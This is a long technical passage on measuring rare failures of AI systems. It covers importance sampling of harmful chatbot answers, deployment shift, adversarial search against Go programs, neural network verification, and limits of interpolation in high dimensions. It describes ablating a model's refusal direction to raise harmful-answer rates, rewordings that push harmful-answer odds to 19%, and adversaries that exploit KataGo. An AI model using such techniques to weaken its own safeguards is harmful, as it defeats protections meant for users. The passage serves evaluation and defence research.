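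To make the copy, Angell and colleagues compare the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes harmful answers more common. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. They limit this by blending the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or by having the original finish an answer that the copy began. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

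Tests of the method on five open models and 313 harmful requests compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers with the raw rate in 10,000 ordinary ones. The two agreed closely for most requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for flattery and invented facts, in tests on two of the models with 20 prompts for each trait.

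The comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. If 10,000 ordinary answers to a request include no harmful ones, the zero-failure bound shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left such requests out of the comparison. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request about five times in a trillion, far too rarely for ordinary sampling to check. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and a reliable judge of harm.

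A precise estimate for one request may not apply to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest rewording. An evaluator therefore still has to sample many wordings.

How many tests the method saves depends on how failures are distributed across requests. If every request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, careful estimates for a few dozen requests would be enough to estimate the overall rate, while the zero-failure bound would take 300,000 tests to show that the rate is no higher than that. But if one request in 100,000 always fails and the rest never do, measuring a thousand requests precisely would miss the problem 99% of the time.

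Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen requests. If F(τ) is the fraction of sampled requests whose estimated probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a sample and the other 70% to a simulated deployment, and predictions from the sample were close to the deployment results. This was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the sample and consisted mostly of rewordings of the same requests.

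### When the deployment distribution changes

The zero-failure bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If 30,000 random queries produce no failures, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If 1% of the traffic then starts coming from a new kind of user, the tests provide no information about those queries. All of them might fail, so the bound for the new mixture is about 1 in 100. If instead the traffic contains only the same inputs as before and none becomes more than ten times as common, the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the test sample was biased, the bound may not hold even before the traffic changes.

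Littlewood and Strigini noted that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability figures between environments. Zhao and colleagues list changes in the distribution of driving conditions, such as new roads and roadworks, among the unsolved problems for self-driving cars. The tail forecasts are also vulnerable to such changes, since Jones and colleagues drew their samples and simulated deployments from the same source and didn't study what happens when the two differ.

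Simulated tests add another source of error, because a simulator can differ from real roads. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). More simulated runs would reduce the noise in the simulated rate, but they wouldn't correct a simulator that makes driving too easy. Comparing the two rates can expose a poor simulator when near misses are this common. But when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that leaves out those failures would appear to match it.

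If the query distribution changes, an evaluator with an accurate map of failure probability across inputs could reweight it for the new distribution without running more tests. Random sampling doesn't provide that map. Random sampling is weakest against an adversary, because even 30,000 successes on random queries don't rule out an input on which the system always fails.

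## The case for searching for the worst inputs

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the deployment distribution. Suppose the robot arm fails on 0.5% of ordinary positions, and a saboteur who knows one of them places some of the objects. If a is the saboteur's share of the objects and p_max is the worst-case failure probability, the failure rate becomes

(1 − a)R + a p_max.

With R at 0.5%, a at 1% and p_max at 100%, the rate is 1.5%, three times the ordinary rate. If the saboteur places every object, R drops out of the formula. Evaluators who expect attackers therefore ask whether a failure region exists and how hard it is to find. The region's size matters only because a larger region is usually easier to find.

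### The chance of missing a small region

Suppose the glare covers a disc of radius 0.04 at an unknown place away from the table's edges, and the arm always fails inside it. The disc's area is π × 0.04², or 0.5% of the table. The disc covers a test point of the 11 by 11 grid only if its centre lies within 0.04 of that point. In each grid square, which has an area of 0.01, the centres that meet this condition fill a quarter circle at each corner, with a combined area of 0.00503. If the centre is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, the grid misses the disc about 50% of the time. With 121 random tests, the chance of a miss is (1 − 0.00503)^121, or 54%.

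When no test point falls inside the disc, every trial succeeds, and interpolation gives a failure rate of zero everywhere, because an interpolated rate can't exceed the rates around it. When one test point falls inside the disc, it fails, and interpolation spreads that failure over the four surrounding squares, for an overall rate of 1%. The true rate is 0.5%, so the estimate is correct when averaged over all the places where the disc might lie, but it is wrong for any particular location.

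If the same area of glare is split into 100 independently scattered discs of radius 0.004, random tests still miss all of it 54% of the time, because only the total area matters, but the grid now misses it 60% of the time. The glare still covers 0.503 grid points on average. A single disc of radius 0.04 can't cover two grid points, so its chance of covering one was also 0.503. With 100 discs, the glare sometimes covers two or more grid points, so the same average leaves more cases with none. The grid does worse than the random tests because 40 of its points lie on the table's border, where this example has no glare.

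### Blocks, strips and points

Software testers distinguish a program's failure rate from its failure pattern, which *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) defines as where the failing inputs lie and what shapes they form. Chan and colleagues sorted the patterns into blocks, narrow strips and scattered points. According to *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019), they thought blocks and strips were probably more common than points. *VPP-ART* (2021) cites five studies in which failing inputs tended to cluster. This research concerns conventional programs, so it can't show how a trained network's failures are arranged.

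A strip of glare is much harder to find with the grid than a disc. Suppose a strip 0.005 wide runs across the whole table, parallel to one side. The grid misses it unless a line of test points falls inside, which has a 5% chance of happening. If one does, 11 test points fail and the interpolated failure rate jumps to 10%.

| Failure pattern, covering 0.5% of the table | Grid misses | 121 random tests miss | Interpolated overall rate after a hit |
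|---|---|---|---|
| Block (one disc, radius 0.04) | 50% | 54% | 1% |
| Strip (0.005 wide) | 95% | 54% | 10% |
| Points (100 discs, radius 0.004) | 60% | 54% | usually 1% |

Adaptive random testing is meant to improve on random testing by spreading the tests out. In a common version, the tester draws several random candidates each time and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. This avoids running two tests on the same block, but the gain is limited. Edge effects aside, the chance of hitting a region at an unknown place can't exceed the average number of tests that fall inside it. For 121 tests and the single disc, that limit is 61%, compared with a 46% chance for random tests. To do much better, a tester has to use the system's responses to choose where to test next.

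### Why clustering also helps attackers

A compact failure region is easy to map once the evaluator has found one failure. A position 0.01 in any direction from a random point inside the disc of radius 0.04 also fails 84% of the time. With the 100 small discs, a position 0.01 from a failure fails about 0.5% of the time, no more often than any other position. If the evaluator knows one failing position in the large disc and a successful one 0.1 away, they can locate the disc's edge to within 0.001 in seven trials by repeatedly halving the gap. Doing this in four directions takes 28 trials, and the evaluator can then move the lamp or keep objects out of the area.

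An attacker can use the same regularity. Someone who places objects at random 500 times has a 92% chance of hitting the 0.5% region at least once. The first failure comes after an average of 199 attempts. If the attacker then keeps repeating it, the arm would fail in about 98% of 10,000 attempts.

The attacker's gain from clustering depends on how precisely they can repeat an input. Suppose they aim at the centre of a disc and miss by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate. They hit the large disc more than 99.9% of the time and a small one about 8% of the time. An attacker who can copy an input exactly, as with a text prompt, needs no cluster if the system always responds to it the same way.

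### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Guided search can find failures that random testing would almost never reach. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opposing program, called an adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't see its weights.

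The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games against a version that chose moves without looking ahead, by inducing KataGo to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this weakness with a fixed rule and searched again. The second adversary found an unrelated weakness in how KataGo handles large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program did not look ahead. When the patched program examined 4,096 continuations per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games.

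Both adversaries were poor Go players that lost even to amateurs. They succeeded by steering the game into positions that competent opponents rarely create. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the second method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, lists five other top programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

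In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the follow-up research, KataGo's developer attributed the failure to a lack of training examples. Ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, and it doesn't generalise well enough to them from the ordinary fights it has trained on. Because these groups are rare, an evaluator who sampled ordinary games at random would also rarely see the failure.

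Matches in 2026 show how far a Go program's ordinary strength and worst-case strength can differ. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo and received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He won the series 2–1 (the Korean journalist 강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later, the former champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic, foolish-looking way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

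### Repairing one weakness at a time

Go should be a favourable setting for repairing an AI's weaknesses, because Go programs are far stronger than people and the rules allow an attacker few options. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and new adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo's developer had already begun one of these defences in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the ring weakness. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but a new adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move. Another adversary, trained with 6% of the computing power used to train its target, found a different blunder, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023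 version when KataGo examined fewer continuations per move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier adversaries. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. The new adversary won 81% of games when the defended program examined 512 continuations per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. An adversary beat that program 78% of the time, according to Scientific American.

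Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. People can barely tell some of them apart and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the programs' defence against one variation didn't reliably work against the next. This makes it risky to interpolate between situations that look alike, because the program may respond to them differently.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and reduced successful attacks on the original weak spot by 96%, but a newly trained attacker found another weak spot.

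### Proving that a region contains no failures

Some researchers respond to this cycle of attack and repair by trying to prove that no failure exists. A test covers one input, whereas a proof covers every input in a region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the task as deciding whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds,

where f is the network, X is the region and ψ is the required property of the output. A program called a verifier either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists.

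Many verifiers work by computing limits on the network's output over a whole region at once. Suppose a tiny network takes a position x between 0 and 1 and produces the score

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2),

and the arm fails if the score drops below −0.5. Over the whole range, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8. The score therefore can't be lower than −0.8, which doesn't settle the question. The verifier splits the range at 0.5 and tries again. In the left half, the first term is at least 0 and the second at most 0.3. In the right half, the first is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.8. The score can't drop below −0.3 in either half, so the arm can't fail anywhere.

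The verifier computes these limits from the network's weights, so it can rule out failures between test points without assuming a Lipschitz constant or a length scale. But a large network may need an enormous number of splits, and therefore a lot of computing time.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that approximate the collision-avoidance table for drones. Each has five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. One property requires the advice "strong right" when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of network and property. Three verifiers settled every one within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. When researchers first attempted these problems,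 some took days and others never finished.

The 139 proofs cover every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, including those between the points of the original table. They don't show that aircraft will avoid each other, because the properties concern the network's advice and not the flights that follow. A counterexample shows that a network can break a rule, but not how often it would do so in the air.

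The verifiers settled every case, so the competition also shows how much a simpler search misses. One entry, built as a baseline, looked for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting the input in whichever direction seemed to bring the network closer to failure. It found 38 of the 47, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have found nothing wrong in the other nine cases. On another set of 60 problems, designed to include counterexamples that such methods struggle to find, the baseline found none and the most successful verifier found 45.

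### Making a grid exhaustive

Instead of proving what happens between test points, engineers can change the system so that nothing different happens there. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this with their own networks for a similar collision-avoidance table. They rounded each input to the nearest value in the table before passing it to the network. With 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four for each of two speeds, the network can receive only

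32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

different inputs. They ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds. On one property, a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to analyse the same network without rounding, while checking the 60 relevant rounded inputs took 0.002 seconds.

Testing a full grid is exhaustive here and requires no assumption about smoothness. The check can also run on the same software as the finished system, which avoids errors from approximating the network's arithmetic. The drawback is that the network treats an aircraft between two grid points as if it were at the nearer one. In earlier simulations, the network's advice was still effective with this rounding.

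The method works only for faults that arise after the rounding. If the robot arm's software rounded each object's position to the nearest grid point, the evaluator could check its response at all 121 grid points. But the glare disturbs the camera before the software has a position to round, so the arm could still fail inside the disc.

### How large a network can researchers verify?

The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, doesn't by itself determine whether a proof is feasible. The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The overall winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network, which covered changes to anywhere from a single pixel to every pixel. For two vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties within the 100 seconds allowed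 for each property. Those properties let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, had already removed the easiest cases.

Even a network trained to make proofs easier can be hard to verify. Researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it failed to finish about 5% of them. The competition used 60 properties from this set, including many of the hardest, and the same verifier settled 38 of them.

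The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, and the judges marked none of its answers there as wrong.

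Verifiers are still far from being able to handle chatbots. The competition's language problems involve a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives 30 numbers summarising a sentence. A verifier that can only submit prompts to a language model and read its answers may have to try every prompt in the worst case, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). If it skips one, it can't tell the model from one that fails only on that prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts.

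There is also no precise rule for what counts as a chatbot failure. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a proof requires a mathematical definition of correct behaviour. Anyone who could write such a definition might not need a neural network. Engineers can specify when a drone should turn right, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful advice.

Verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the pass mark may not hold when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that other software can check.

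### Failures without a failure rate

Critics of worst-case search object that it can't show how often a system fails. Suppose one arm fails on 0.5% of the table and another on 5%. A good search will find a failure in both, and both have a worst-case failure probability of 100%, but the second arm fails ten times as often in ordinary use. The share of tests that fail doesn't show the failure rate either, because a search favours inputs that are likely to fail, as it did with the runway detector.

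An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. If 500 random tests find no failures, the zero-failure bound limits the failure region to about 0.6% of the table. A guided search gives no such limit, because its tests aren't a random sample and nobody knows how likely it was to find a failure that exists. Wang and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly an opponent could exploit KataGo.

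Tseng and colleagues ran into this problem during their nine rounds of attack and repair. In three rounds, the adversary did relatively poorly, which made the defended program look robust. The final adversary later beat all three programs, even when the programs searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training on strategies they couldn't improve. The three programs were probably no safer than the others.

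Almost any complex system fails on some input, so it may be more informative to measure how hard such an input is to find. Tseng and colleagues use the computing power needed to train a successful adversary. By this measure, nine rounds of repair made KataGo harder to attack, but only when it examined more than 256 continuations per move. At 256, the fresh adversary learned to beat it sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended version. The measure can also overstate safety, because someone may find an attack that takes less computing power than any found so far.

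For small networks, proof can supply the missing rate. A probabilistic verifier divides the inputs into pieces that it has proved safe, pieces that it has proved unsafe, and pieces that it can't yet classify. Weighting each piece by how often its inputs occur in use gives

weight of unsafe pieces ≤ R ≤ 1 − weight of safe pieces.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) applies this approach to ACAS Xu, ignoring pieces with a probability below 1 in 100,000. Its method mostly gave tighter limits than an existing one in similar computing time. A third method timed out on every network. The limits hold however sharply the failures begin and end, but, like an estimate from random sampling, they depend on knowing the deployment distribution.

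## How the number of input dimensions limits interpolation

Maps of failure rates usually cover two or three conditions, while the system under test receives far more input. Liao and colleagues mapped three conditions, but their robot-control model computed the robot's movements from two cameras' images and a written instruction. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. An evaluator could try to include more of the input in the map, or leave it out and hope that the few mapped conditions are enough.

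### How fast a grid grows

With 11 points along each coordinate, a grid needs 121 tests in two dimensions, 1,331 in three and 1,771,561 in six. At a minute per trial, roughly the pace of the robot study, one trial at every point of the six-dimensional grid would take more than three years of continuous testing. With only 121 tests, a six-dimensional grid could have just two values per coordinate, because three would require 729 tests.

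Assuming a smooth failure rate doesn't prevent this growth. Suppose each of d coordinates runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate. Suppose also that the failure rate has Lipschitz constant L, and the evaluator wants to guarantee an error of at most e at every input.

Now suppose every test shows a failure rate of exactly 50%. At an input whose nearest test is a distance r away, the true rate could be as low as 50% − Lr or as high as 50% + Lr, so any estimate could be wrong by at least Lr. The guarantee therefore requires a test within e/L of every input. The inputs that close to a given test fill at most a cube with sides of 2e/L, whose volume is (2e/L)^d. The cubes around all n tests have to cover a space of volume 1, so

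n ≥ (L/2e)^d.

If L is 1 and e is 5 percentage points, the evaluator needs at least 100 tests in two dimensions and a million in six. Noise would raise the number of trials. The earlier error limits for bilinear interpolation shrink with the grid spacing, but in many dimensions a fine grid requires too many tests.

Choosing the tests adaptively doesn't lower this minimum, because every result could be 50% wherever the evaluator tests next. A better surrogate model doesn't lower it either. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) stresses that if the only assumption is that the surface belongs to such a smoothness class, the limit applies to neural networks as much as to any other way of fitting a surface. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates why by dividing the space into 2^d blocks and placing a bump in each, pointing up or down. A test in one block gives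 no information about the direction of the bump in another, and 30 coordinates give more than a billion blocks.

Even extremely smooth surfaces can be this hard to map. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, describe a proof by Novak and Woźniakowski for functions whose partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. The proof uses a family of such functions with 2^(d/2) adjustable coefficients, where d is the number of coordinates and is even. Each test point where a function must be zero adds one linear equation that the coefficients must satisfy. With fewer tests than coefficients, some function in the family is zero at every test point but still reaches 1 or −1 elsewhere. Adding half of that function to a constant 50% gives one possible failure-rate surface, and subtracting half of it gives another. Both equal 50% at every test point, but at some input one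 is 0% and the other is 100%. For 100 coordinates, ruling this out would take about 10^15 tests.

### Why the average is easier

With a fixed set of tests, even the overall failure rate is hard to guarantee. Krieg and Ullrich show that when L is 1 and inputs are spread evenly, the possible error is at least

(1/8) n^(−1/d).

The argument compares two surfaces that share the same value at every test. Away from the tests, one rises with the distance to the nearest test and the other falls. Small cubes around the tests can be sized to cover at most half the space. Outside the cubes, one surface is well above the shared value and the other is well below it, so their averages differ. Both surfaces give the same test results, so no single estimate based on those results can be close to both averages. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 percentage point in d dimensions takes at least 12.5^d tests,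 or about 3.8 million in six dimensions.

Random sampling from the deployment distribution has a standard error of

√(R(1 − R)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n),

which doesn't contain d. With 2,500 random tests, the standard error is at most 1 percentage point, whether the input has six coordinates or 30,000. This is a typical error and not a guarantee, and it applies only to the average. For a map that has to be accurate at every input, Krieg and Ullrich report that random tests still leave the exponential growth in place, even on the very smooth functions in Novak and Woźniakowski's proof.

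### What a map of a few conditions shows

An evaluator who maps only a few conditions can avoid the large grid. Let x stand for the conditions on the map and z for everything else, such as the lighting, the object's orientation and the exact wording of the instruction. If z varies during testing as it does in use, the measured failure rate at x is an average:

p̄(x) = Σ v(z | x) p(x, z),

where v(z | x) is how often z occurs together with x. Mathematicians call this a projection. Weighting p̄(x) by how often each x occurs gives exactly the overall failure rate R, so the evaluator doesn't need to know z, or even list what it contains.

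The projection can be smooth even when p is not. Suppose the arm fails whenever x + z is greater than 1, with z equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any fixed z, the failure rate jumps from 0 to 100% at x = 1 − z. Averaged over z, the failure rate is x, a straight line that linear interpolation reproduces exactly. Averaging removes the jump here because its location changes with z. If the arm instead failed whenever x exceeded 0.4, regardless of z, the average would still jump at x = 0.4. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (2017) gives conditions under which averaging a discontinuous function over some of its variables leaves a smooth function of the others.

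Averaging over z can hide important variation in the failure rate. Suppose that at every position x, 1% of the values of z always make the arm fail and the other 99% never do, and that the failing values differ from one position to the next. The projected surface is then a flat 1%. In 605 trials with z drawn as in use, the evaluator would see about six failures scattered over the table, and pooling the trials would give a good estimate of the overall rate. Interpolation between well-measured points would also be accurate. But an adversary who can choose z can make the arm fail every time at any position, and a finer grid over x would not reveal this because it would still show a 1% failure rate everywhere.

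In this example, all the variation in p comes from z. *High dimensional integration of kinks and jumps* (2017) shows that averaging a function over a variable removes every component that depends on that variable, including its interactions with other variables. A surrogate fitted to p̄ could therefore match p̄ perfectly and still explain none of the difference between failed and successful trials.

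An evaluator can't tell from the trial record alone whether it came from this arm or from one that has a 1% chance of failing under every combination of conditions. Rerunning a failed trial with the same z would usually show which arm it is, because the first would fail again and the second would succeed 99% of the time. Repeating the same z is easy with a saved prompt or a simulator but much harder on a real table, where the evaluator may not know which detail to reproduce.

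Averages can also hide strong effects that point in opposite directions. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated an outcome that rises steeply with one variable when a second is positive and falls just as steeply when the second is negative. The average outcome, plotted against the first variable, was nearly flat. Drawing a separate curve for each observation, with its other variables held fixed, revealed the two groups. An evaluator who records the lighting could do the same for the robot arm, and might find that raising the table helps in bright light and hurts in dim light.

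Liao and colleagues kept the lighting, the object's orientation and the arm's approximate starting position constant, so their results describe a slice of the surface near one setting of those factors, not an average over all settings. If 1% of lighting conditions made an arm fail everywhere, an evaluator who picked one lighting condition at random and used it for every trial would have a 99% chance of seeing none of these failures, however many trials they ran. Estimating the overall failure rate requires varying these factors as they vary in use.

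### Structures that reduce the number of tests

The million-test calculations allow for every surface of a given smoothness, but real systems may have a simpler structure. The simplest is additivity, where each condition raises or lowers the failure rate by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. The evaluator can then start from one baseline and change one coordinate at a time, which takes 61 tests instead of 1,771,561 for six coordinates with 11 values each. If pairs of coordinates can also interact, but never three or more, 1,561 tests are enough.

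The robot study offers some support, since changing several conditions at once had roughly the sum of their separate effects. But that finding concerned average scores, and small failure regions usually depend on a combination of conditions. For example, a point is inside the disc of glare at (0.35, 0.35) only if both its coordinates are close to 0.35. Tests that start from the middle of the table and change only one coordinate would all miss the disc, so the additive prediction would be zero everywhere.

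Alternatively, only a few coordinates may matter much. Krieg and Ullrich describe classes of functions in which the influence of successive coordinates falls quickly enough for the number of tests to grow only as a power of d. For some of these classes, the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which coordinates are influential, though the known method may then need too much computing to be feasible.

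There is some evidence that scientific simulators have such structure. In *Sparse Probabilistic Richardson Extrapolation*, Oates, Howey and Karvonen (2026) studied how simulation results depend on settings such as the time step and the fineness of the mesh. The guarantees for an earlier method required at least 20 billion runs for four settings. All the simulators they examined had a simpler structure that reduced the number of runs needed. But they treat this structure as a hypothesis to check against data for each simulator, and their results don't show that AI failures have it.

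A sharp boundary can make interpolation harder by making the failure rate depend on interactions among many inputs. Suppose the failure rate depends only on one weighted sum of many normally distributed inputs. If it changes gradually with the sum, most of its variation comes from individual inputs and interactions among a few of them, however many inputs there are. If it jumps at a threshold, the typical number of inputs in an interaction can grow at least as fast as the square root of the total number of inputs, according to *Pre-integration via Active Subspaces* (2022). Averaging over a single input with enough weight in the sum can smooth the jump and bring that number back down.

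Sparse grids, which build on Smolyak's work in the 1960s, use fine spacing along a few coordinates at a time and leave out points that would need fine spacing along many coordinates at once. Rehme compares them with a full grid of 33 points per coordinate, which has 1.3 billion points in six dimensions. The sparse grid has 2,561, or 2.9 million if it includes the edges of the space. Accuracy suffers only slightly if the surface has bounded mixed derivatives. In two dimensions, this limits how sharply the surface bends along x and along y, and also how quickly the bending along x itself bends along y.

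Without bounded mixed derivatives, the 2,561 points can miss an entire region of failures. Each point has at least two of its six coordinates exactly at 0.5, so none lies in the block where all six are below 0.5, which makes up 1.6% of the space. A system that always failed in that block and never failed elsewhere would pass every test. If the same number of points were chosen at random, about 40 would fall in the block. Even with bounded mixed derivatives, the number of tests needed to estimate the failure rate accurately at every input can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the functions in Novak and Woźniakowski's proof also meet that condition.

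The inputs may also vary in fewer ways than their number of dimensions suggests. If only the object's position changes, the possible camera images form a two-dimensional sheet inside the 30,000-dimensional space of all images. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* names this kind of structure, a manifold, as one way to avoid exponential growth. The evaluator can then map the failure rate by position and ignore most of the pixel space, provided that this rate is smooth along the sheet and real images stay on it. A new shadow or an attacker's changes to individual pixels would move an image off the sheet.

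### Which prompts are close together?

Prompts have no obvious distance between them, unlike positions on a table. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) lists several possible measures, including the number of token edits that turn one prompt into another, the distance between their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), and whether they belong to the same family of rewordings. These measures can give conflicting results. "Delete the file" and "Don't delete the file" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "Leave the file where it is" shares few words with "Don't delete the file" but means much the same.

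A Lipschitz constant for prompts is therefore defined only once the evaluator has chosen a distance, and some choices make it trivial. With edit distance, for example, two different prompts are always at least one edit apart, and their failure rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. Every system thus has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 per edit, even if changing one word takes it from never failing to always failing. To predict the failure rate ten edits away to within 5 points, the evaluator would need a constant of at most 0.005 per edit. The evaluator would also have many neighbours to cover, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in a single token.

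At the other extreme, an evaluator could define the distance between two prompts as the difference between their failure rates. Nearby prompts would then have similar failure rates by definition, but calculating the distance would require knowing the rates the evaluator wants to predict.

Distances based on the model's own behaviour have a milder version of this problem. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) compared one-token rewordings of 200 bank-customer messages. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary distance between embeddings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the change in the model's next-token probabilities. A distance that adds up the model's sensitivity along the path from one prompt to the other reached 0.84, but calculating it takes more computing than running the model on both prompts and comparing the results. Measuring sensitivity only at the original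 message gave a correlation of 0.22, about the same as ordinary distance. In the older GPT-2-small, measuring it there did help, raising the correlation from 0.06 to 0.35.

Some embeddings carry useful information about failures. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13b-chat, the distance between the model's internal states for a question and its worst paraphrase was correlated with the loss in performance. But an embedding, or a single score such as difficulty, can give the same or nearly the same value to many different prompts. A curve of failure rate against difficulty is a projection that omits z, everything about the prompt that the score doesn't capture. The curve may be smooth and give the right overall rate for ordinary users, but an attacker looks for the one wording at a given difficulty that always makes the model fail.

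## Whether AI failures vary smoothly: the measurements

Interpolation and fitted surfaces work only if neighbouring inputs have similar failure rates, and researchers can measure whether they do. The robot arm's scores and many of the driving results changed gradually enough for a surrogate to predict them. But Go programs that had learned to defend against one trap lost to another that people could barely distinguish from the first. Newer measurements cover simulated worlds and language models.

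A useful yardstick is the correlation ρ between the failure rates of neighbouring inputs. Suppose the rates have variance τ² across all inputs. An evaluator who predicts the overall average for every input has a mean squared error of τ². One who copies the rate of a neighbour has a mean squared error of

2(1 − ρ)τ²,

which is the variance of the difference between two quantities that each have variance τ² and a correlation of ρ. Copying the neighbour therefore beats using the average only if ρ is above 0.5. Partial pooling, applied to the neighbour's rate, can reduce the error to (1 − ρ²)τ². It never does worse than the average if the evaluator knows ρ, but at a correlation of 0.2 it removes only 4% of the error.

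### Positions in a simulated world

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after a series of actions, so that a robot's software can compare plans before acting. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary starting conditions in which these predictions go badly wrong. Their main test used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block to a goal. Six coordinates described each starting condition, giving the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. For each starting condition, they ran the task with several random seeds and averaged roughly the worst 40% of the prediction errors. This average lies between a typical error and a worst case, and it isn't a failure rate.

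To test whether high-error conditions are close to other high-error conditions, the researchers took the eight worst conditions from their search, moved one coordinate at a time to the next value on the grid, and measured the errors with new seeds. The average error in these neighbourhoods was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around conditions with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. With another set of seeds, the gap was smaller, 0.997 against about 0.65. Each average includes the central condition and up to 12 neighbours, but one bad result can't double the average of a group that size. The grid steps were also large. One step moved the agent 120 pixels, a third of the distance between its extreme positions, so the high errors extended over wide areas.

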